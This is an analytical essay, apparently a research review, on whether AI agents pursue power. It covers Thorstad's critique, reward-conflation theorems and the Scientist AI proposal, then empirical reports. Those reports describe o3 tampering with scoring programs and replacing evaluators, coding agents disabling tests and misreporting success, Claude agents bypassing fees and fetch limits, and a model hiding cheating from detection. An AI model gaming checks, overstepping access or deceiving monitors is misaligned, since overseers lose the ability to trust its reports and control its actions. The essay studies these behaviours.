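2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim is much stronger still, as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

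Suppose the cleaning robot has a 95 per cent chance of getting the floor clean, and seizing control of the building's electricity, so that nobody can switch it off, would raise this to 99 per cent. If a clean floor is worth 100 points, the seizure adds 4 points to the robot's expected score. A robot that loses 5 points for overriding people will leave the electricity alone. But if the robot's goal is to clean as many floors as possible, control of enough buildings might be worth millions of points, and a 5-point penalty would be too small to prevent the seizure.

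Thorstad argues that the argument needs agents that either put far too little weight on human disempowerment or value some other goal so much that it outweighs everything else. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents with such extreme faults. In a common example from Stuart Russell, a system gives every living person tumours to test cancer drugs faster. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o refused and explained why the plan was wrong.

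That answer is evidence that language models understand the objection, but much weaker evidence that they would act on it. The versions of o3 that broke their promise to a supervisor could presumably have explained what is wrong with breaking promises. Thorstad draws the same distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He asks defenders to argue that motivation will be lacking instead of assuming it. It seems fair to ask those who expect models to be morally motivated to argue for that too.

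Defenders can also reply that their argument needs only a weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. On Thorstad's account, Carlsmith argues that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and that the problem will grow until humanity has lost control. This could be true even if most agents were too scrupulous to seek power in this way. But instrumental convergence would then give the argument less support, because defenders would also have to show how often training produces the exceptions.

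Ngo and the philosopher Adam Bales give flawed rewards and goal misgeneralisation as reasons to expect exceptions, and add that a system with a harmful goal has a motive to hide it. Thorstad accepts that all this happens to some degree, but replies that the known examples are mild, that many involve very simple systems, and that broader training makes a goal less likely to go wrong. The last point is more convincing for a goal like running to the right in CoinRun than for one like satisfying the grader.

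### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem concerns keeping options open, which is very different from taking over. An agent with more power in Turner and colleagues' sense is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those could include helping people or saving whales. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

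The next objection is that the same counting can also favour harmless behaviour. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the office has two, then 98 per cent of the ways of assigning distinct rewards favour Dreamland. So either designers can easily make agents retire by adding harmless states, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will want.

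The second alternative is surely right, and it seriously weakens the theorem as a forecast. It weakens Omohundro's informal argument less, because that argument never relied on counting states. A robot whose goal is clean floors has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't clean the office in either case. This reasoning depends on the goal being about the outside world, as most goals that people have a use for are.

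Thorstad's last objection is that the swaps in the proof are little evidence of how an agent will act, because an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, designers choose a reward function for a reason, not at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, and add that reward functions without bad incentives may still be hard to specify.

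One way to meet the objection is to count only the goals consistent with a system's training rewards. In a 2023 follow-up, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that a system learns one of these goals, and show that under simplifying assumptions it is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to the question of how trained systems will behave, but the answer still depends on how likely training is to produce each of those goals.

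### When a means becomes an end

In the cases so far, the planner chose the means itself, but designers can also put a means into the reward by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

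The cleaning robot can illustrate their main example, which has three states. The robot waits in a corridor, where it scores nothing, and at each step there is a one per cent chance that an office becomes free. When one does, the robot takes one step to fill its bucket, losing 1 point, and another to clean the office, earning 100, then returns to the corridor. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

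Suppose the designers give the robot 5 points for every step it spends filling the bucket. The full cycle then earns 105 points, about 1.03 per step, but filling the bucket for ever earns 5 per step. A robot that maximises its score leaves the tap running and never cleans anything. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this small world. Any bonus above about 0.99 points would have the same effect, and 0.99 points is less than one per cent of the reward for cleaning.

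Marklund and colleagues describe such a reward as a mixture,

*r̂* = (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*\*,

where *r* is the true reward, *V*\* measures how promising a state is for the future, and *β* is the degree of conflation. With the robot's numbers, a *β* of about 0.02 is enough to cause the failure. They prove that in this three-state world any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the chance to earn it comes rarely enough.

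Two properties of the environment make this happen:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a low reward and a promising future, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes.

A reward learned from human choices can easily contain this mistake. The standard method shows people two clips of behaviour and assumes they prefer the one with more reward in it. But people also care about what is likely to happen after the clip, and a robot with a full bucket looks about to do something useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given enough single-step clips, the method learns *V*\* itself, up to a constant. In the bucket example, the robot would then fail whenever cleaning an office was worth more than about 1.01 points.

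Something similar actually happened in a 2018 study that used learned rewards. An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Patients start by resisting the urge for a minute and work up to longer periods. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the highest-scoring treatment is an endless series of one-minute exercises.

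Conflation can make a system resist shutdown even when its designers want it to shut down. If they reward steps towards shutdown, the system gets the most reward by taking such steps indefinitely without ever shutting down. It stays on to keep collecting that reward, whereas in the usual argument a system avoids shutdown as a means to some other goal.

The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect real rewards to mix means and ends less neatly than their formula does. Designers who write rewards by hand have a known way to encourage progress safely. They can give the robot points for reaching a promising state and take them back when it leaves, so that it gains nothing by lingering or going in circles. This is harder to do when the mistake is inside a learned reward model.

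### Keeping the world model and leaving out the goal

If the trouble comes from combining a world model with a search for good outcomes, an obvious remedy is to build only the world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. The system could help scientists and support safer AI research. It could also act as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

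The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero to build it, in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada and Germany have since jointly promised up to $300 million, according to a Chinese-language PR Newswire release. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale.

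*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two main conditions on training. The first is that the data must present a statement as something a certain author wrote, and leave whether it is true as a separate question. An ordinary language model that reads "AI systems should resist shutdown" learns to write similar things, whereas the proposed system would learn only that someone wrote it. The second condition is that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it, because a system trained to make its forecasts come true could learn to change the world to fit them.

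Under these conditions, they prove that

(probability that training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose untrained predictors are drawn at random and grouped by their training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

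Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all fit together. If a disaster needed 30 separate underestimates of risk, and each independently had a 50% chance of occurring, all 30 would occur together about once in a billion times. But a network that contained a planner with its own goal would make all 30 errors for the same reason, so they would not be independent. The safety of the design therefore depends on *C*, which depends on whether training tends to produce such networks. They argue that any such tendency would be accidental because training never rewards harmful outcomes, but they do not measure it. Like Turner and colleagues' theorem, the argument starts by counting possibilities, although it has an explicit term for what the count leaves out.

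Training a system to predict accurately might produce a planner by accident. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a system has to find good moves, and to predict how an engineer will fix a fault, it may have to find the fix. If search helps with prediction, training will favour networks that search. This may be why Leela's chess network learned to look ahead. The Scientist AI design also explicitly includes something close to search, since it generates candidate explanations and weighs them by their probability.

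However, a system can search for the move a grandmaster would play without trying to win. The difference lies in how it scores its candidates. A predictor that scores them by how well they fit the evidence can model a schemer without scheming. It becomes dangerous if some part of it starts to score its own answers by their effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a planner of this kind could exist in the network's weights and give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would still have to depart from honest prediction in a coordinated way, which training penalises and which they expect to be rare.

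Even a perfectly honest predictor can affect what it predicts. A published election forecast may change how people vote, and sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary software choose between such forecasts by rules that people can inspect. Another option, from the 2025 proposal, is to ask what would happen if the prediction had no influence.

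The other difficulty is that people can turn the predictor into a planner. It is already one of a planner's three parts, and a programmer can add the other two with a loop that proposes actions, uses the predictor to estimate what each would lead to, and keeps the best. The safety theorem does not cover the resulting system. Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor check each action for harm before the system carries it out. But a planner that keeps the highest-scoring plan that passes the check is also searching for plans whose harm the check underestimates. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that a plan that gets past one check still has to get past others.

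## What the failures of current language-model agents show

Companies already deploy language models as agents that write and run code, search the web and fill in forms with little supervision. An automatic check often decides whether the work counts as finished, so an agent has many chances to pass the check without doing what the user wanted. But a language model has an advantage over the cleaning robot, whose only information about its designers' wishes is the score they gave it. The language model has learned about what people want and why from an enormous amount of text.

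### Whether understanding the goal is enough

In one experiment, a simulated gardener earned more reward the fewer dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad accepts that such things happen when designers have to turn their wishes into a formula, but sees no reason to assume that advanced systems will need one. He follows the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad's main example is GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours. He also asked it about the game with keys and chests, and it explained that hoarding keys makes no sense when only chests earn points.

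Few people now doubt that models understand what users want, but the evidence on whether they act on it is much less reassuring. Much of that evidence comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests what AI models can do.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scoring program would time it and compare its output with a correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so the result looked correct and almost instant. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

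METR then asked o3 ten times whether the first of these plans fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so that plan is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted, so some of those cases may be misunderstandings.

How often this happened depended heavily on the task. o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. Models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain the difference, though its tasks may also be harder.

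On one task, asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran the task, from RE-Bench, 20 times with each of several added instructions. o3 planned an exploit in 16 of 20 runs with no added instruction, and in 19 of 20 when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The difference of three runs may be chance. But if understanding the designer's intention were enough to prevent exploits, the request should have lowered the rate sharply. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

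People who attempted the same tasks for METR could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. These people had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late.

METR raises the possibility that o3 took the tasks for puzzles in which an unusual solution is part of the challenge, and a defender of the optimistic argument could make the same reply. Ordinary software work provides better evidence, because deleting the tests is clearly not an acceptable solution there. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2 per cent. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. Others knew that disabling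 tests was wrong, since they wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't do it, but quietly disabled them anyway. The great majority of sessions contained nothing so serious.

More specific instructions work better. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, researchers put models in eight situations where an unwanted action would score well. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quarterly quota and can reach it only by recording sales that don't count. When the prompt named the exploit and forbade it, every model used it less often except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales task, the rate fell almost to zero. The researchers point out that designers usually couldn't write such a prompt, because they seldom know every possible exploit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument holds only for models that do not depend on such a prompt.

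Some records of cheating don't bear on this question. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood, because it wants to know whether a test measures what it should. It reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking the site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15 per cent. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, found later versions of the code in the project's history, as a sensible programmer might well do if nobody had ruled it out.

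In another of NIST's examples, which is harder to excuse, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. They presumably also understood the tasks better, so better understanding alone doesn't seem to improve behaviour.

### Incidents outside the test environment

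Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has found minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

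At least the last two kinds look like the subgoals that planning produces. The cleaning robot takes a key card because a locked door blocks its way to a dirty floor. Here, a fee or a limit blocked the agent from a page it was trying to read. Claude need not want data or access for its own sake to behave this way.

Anthropic regards these cases as much less severe than the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that it had disclosed in July and September. It calls the models' actions in those incidents misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models kept trying to solve the exercises it had set them and sometimes tried to stop. They did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. When researchers altered the record of one incident to make the setting look less like a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and carried on. This is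 another case of a model understanding the possible harm without restraining itself, but it was pursuing the goal Anthropic had given it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a later search through recent internal evaluations for models breaking out of their test environments. The search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources, but it did find that models had made use of mistakes in how people had set up the environments.

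Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. It reported the change in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that accompanies the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low".

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

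In these incidents the models kept to one task, but agents also fail in ways that seem to have no direction at all. Run the same agent again and it may fail differently, or succeed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind of failure will dominate as models improve. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

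Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when a model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures have no consistent direction.

In the coding tasks, for example, an automatic test records 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it doesn't. If a share *p* of the runs pass, the average result is *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

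| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. With several tests, it also depends on how the failures are spread across them. For example, a model that scores 50 per cent over two tests has an incoherence of 0 if it always passes one and always fails the other, but 0.5 if it passes each of them half the time.

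Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about a model's own attitudes to safety, such as how it feels about being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still much more incoherent, although about equally accurate, and the same was true of coding runs with more actions. Yet when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency, and a model may instead take longer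 because it has lost track of what it is doing.

Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to their number. This is little help to an agent that has to act, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, had less bias and less variance. On easy questions variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions bias fell faster, and incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate survey, people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, while different people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured only people's impressions.

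The last experiment bears most directly on learned optimisers. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and trained networks of different sizes to predict its steps. They then let each network take its own steps, each starting where the last had ended. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. On average the larger networks headed for the right place, but individual runs scattered around it. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to take a long, coherent series of steps.

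If that holds generally, we should expect something like industrial accidents from advanced AI more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Whether inconsistent failures rule out a wrong goal

I think the experiment with the optimiser supports less than this, because every training example came from an optimiser with the right objective. A larger network copies the optimiser better, so its bias was bound to shrink. If the optimiser had been heading for some other point, a larger network would presumably have learned to head there too, and would still have missed the intended point, whatever its size.

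The experiment with the optimiser supports the narrower claim that a network that learns from a correct objective will start to aim at that objective before it can reliably achieve it.

Hägele and colleagues recognise this limit. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, since the right answer to a science question is exactly what the designers want. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, this gap would come to dominate as the other errors shrink, so they see their results as a reason to work *more* on reward hacking and misspecified goals.

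Errors on benchmark questions are also a doubtful measure of goal pursuit. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about a chemical reaction has a large bias, probably because it learned a false fact, but it isn't pursuing a goal.

The measure can also miss a goal that an agent does have. If an agent deliberately deleted a company's backups in one run out of 100, its error-incoherence on the test "are the backups intact?" would be 0.99, and the failure would look like noise. An agent that tampered with the tests so that they always passed would show no error.

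How consistent an agent appears depends largely on whether researchers compare its methods or its results. In one task, o3 read the answer from memory, in another it redefined "equals", and in a third it replaced the evaluator. These methods had little in common, but all three led to a high score. A planner should vary its methods with the circumstances, so a system can behave in varied ways and still achieve the same result very consistently.

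Hägele and colleagues give a more theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems that change over time according to some rule optimise a fixed objective, so a model is unlikely to become one of them without considerable effort. This argument has the same weakness as predicting power-seeking by counting reward functions, because developers don't pick systems at random. They also put a great deal of effort into training models to finish the tasks they start.

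The study still helps correct the view of a model as a consistent maximiser. An agent that drifts off task halfway through a plan with many steps will fail to complete it, whether the goal is good or bad. But this drift also spoils legitimate work, so developers have good reason to eliminate it.

### Planned exploits and learned habits

Even when a model exploits its reward consistently, it need not have planned to. MIRI describes how one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with that reward model learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. None of this required a model to work out that mentioning goblins would raise its score.

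Wang and colleagues sort exploits by their target: surface features such as length, gaps in what the evaluator checks, the evaluator's own biases, or the surrounding tests and logs. Habit is enough to explain why a model mentions goblins or pads an answer. Rewriting an unfamiliar scoring program requires at least partly understanding what it does, which makes planning a more likely explanation.

A planner, unlike a habit, can find an exploit that training never rewarded, and it should ignore an exploit when it expects no benefit. The evidence that o3 plans its exploits is mixed. It tailored its code for the graphics processor to the specific scoring program. But on a task about programming contests, it often assumed that the answers were stored where it could read them and wrote code to do so, although there were no stored answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might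 have instilled it. METR also notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in any of these evaluations.

Varying how much models reason is one way to distinguish the two explanations. More reasoning should make exploits rarer if they are impulsive and models reason well about right and wrong, but more common if models arrive at exploits by reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports this comparison for six models. Three were given reasoning budgets of 2,480 or 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and the rest were run on their developers' "low" and "high" settings. All six exploited the tasks more often with more reasoning, but for three of the six the difference was within the margin of error.

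The detailed results are mixed. For every model, more reasoning led to fewer exploits on at least one task. The two Claude models exploited the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it, which looks more like habit than a result of reasoning. Extra reasoning can also make a model better at carrying out an exploit it would have tried anyway, so even a clear rise in exploits wouldn't prove that reasoning led the model to attempt them.

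In the same study, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploits by an average of 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others. Much of this training used coding problems, so the models may have carried over particular tricks that earned reward there. They may instead have picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. The researchers say they can't tell which, because they have no access to the training of the leading models.

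Another approach is to change what a model believes about its situation. When Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, its behaviour shifted to match what it believed the grader preferred. This would not have happened if the behaviour were a habit that ignored the grader.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something simpler in November 2026. One added line told the model that its environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in a task designed to tempt it fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a wider set of such tasks. In some of the runs where it did cheat, it misreported the numbers in its own code. The author calls the results very tentative.

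Fable 5.2 could learn from the added line both that it was being tested and what the test was for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation improved its behaviour substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made it substantially worse. Fable 5.2 may therefore have been hiding a tendency to cheat because it thought it was being watched, or it may have learned from the line what the user wanted.

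Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did *worse* in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about. So a model can do badly in a test because it has misunderstood what is being tested, or well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

Developers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises it is being tested, but they don't yet say enough about the effects of that recognition. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to an actual choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The card gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made those choices better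 or worse.

The spread of an exploit to new settings is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because habits can spread too. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained an experimental model in real coding environments. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. Wang and colleagues think that a model which learns to exploit one evaluator may learn to treat evaluators in general as separate from the task and as something to manage, which would help a planner. But Mishra and colleagues' models carried the habit of choosing option A into subjects where it brought no reward.

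Habit and planning may well work together. Training could teach a model to look for ways round checks, and the model could then reason about how to get round a particular one. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, has evidence of both. Cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour during the later stages of training, and Anthropic traced at least some of the effects to specific training data. In one case, though, the model reasoned explicitly about how to avoid detection, and submitted a less suspicious answer instead of a nearly perfect one that it had obviously obtained by cheating.

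A more decisive experiment would use the method that researchers applied to the Sokoban network. Researchers would find where a model represents the scoring program, alter that representation so that the exploit no longer appears to raise the score, and change nothing else. The model should then drop a planned exploit or switch to one that fits the altered representation, but it should continue a habitual one.
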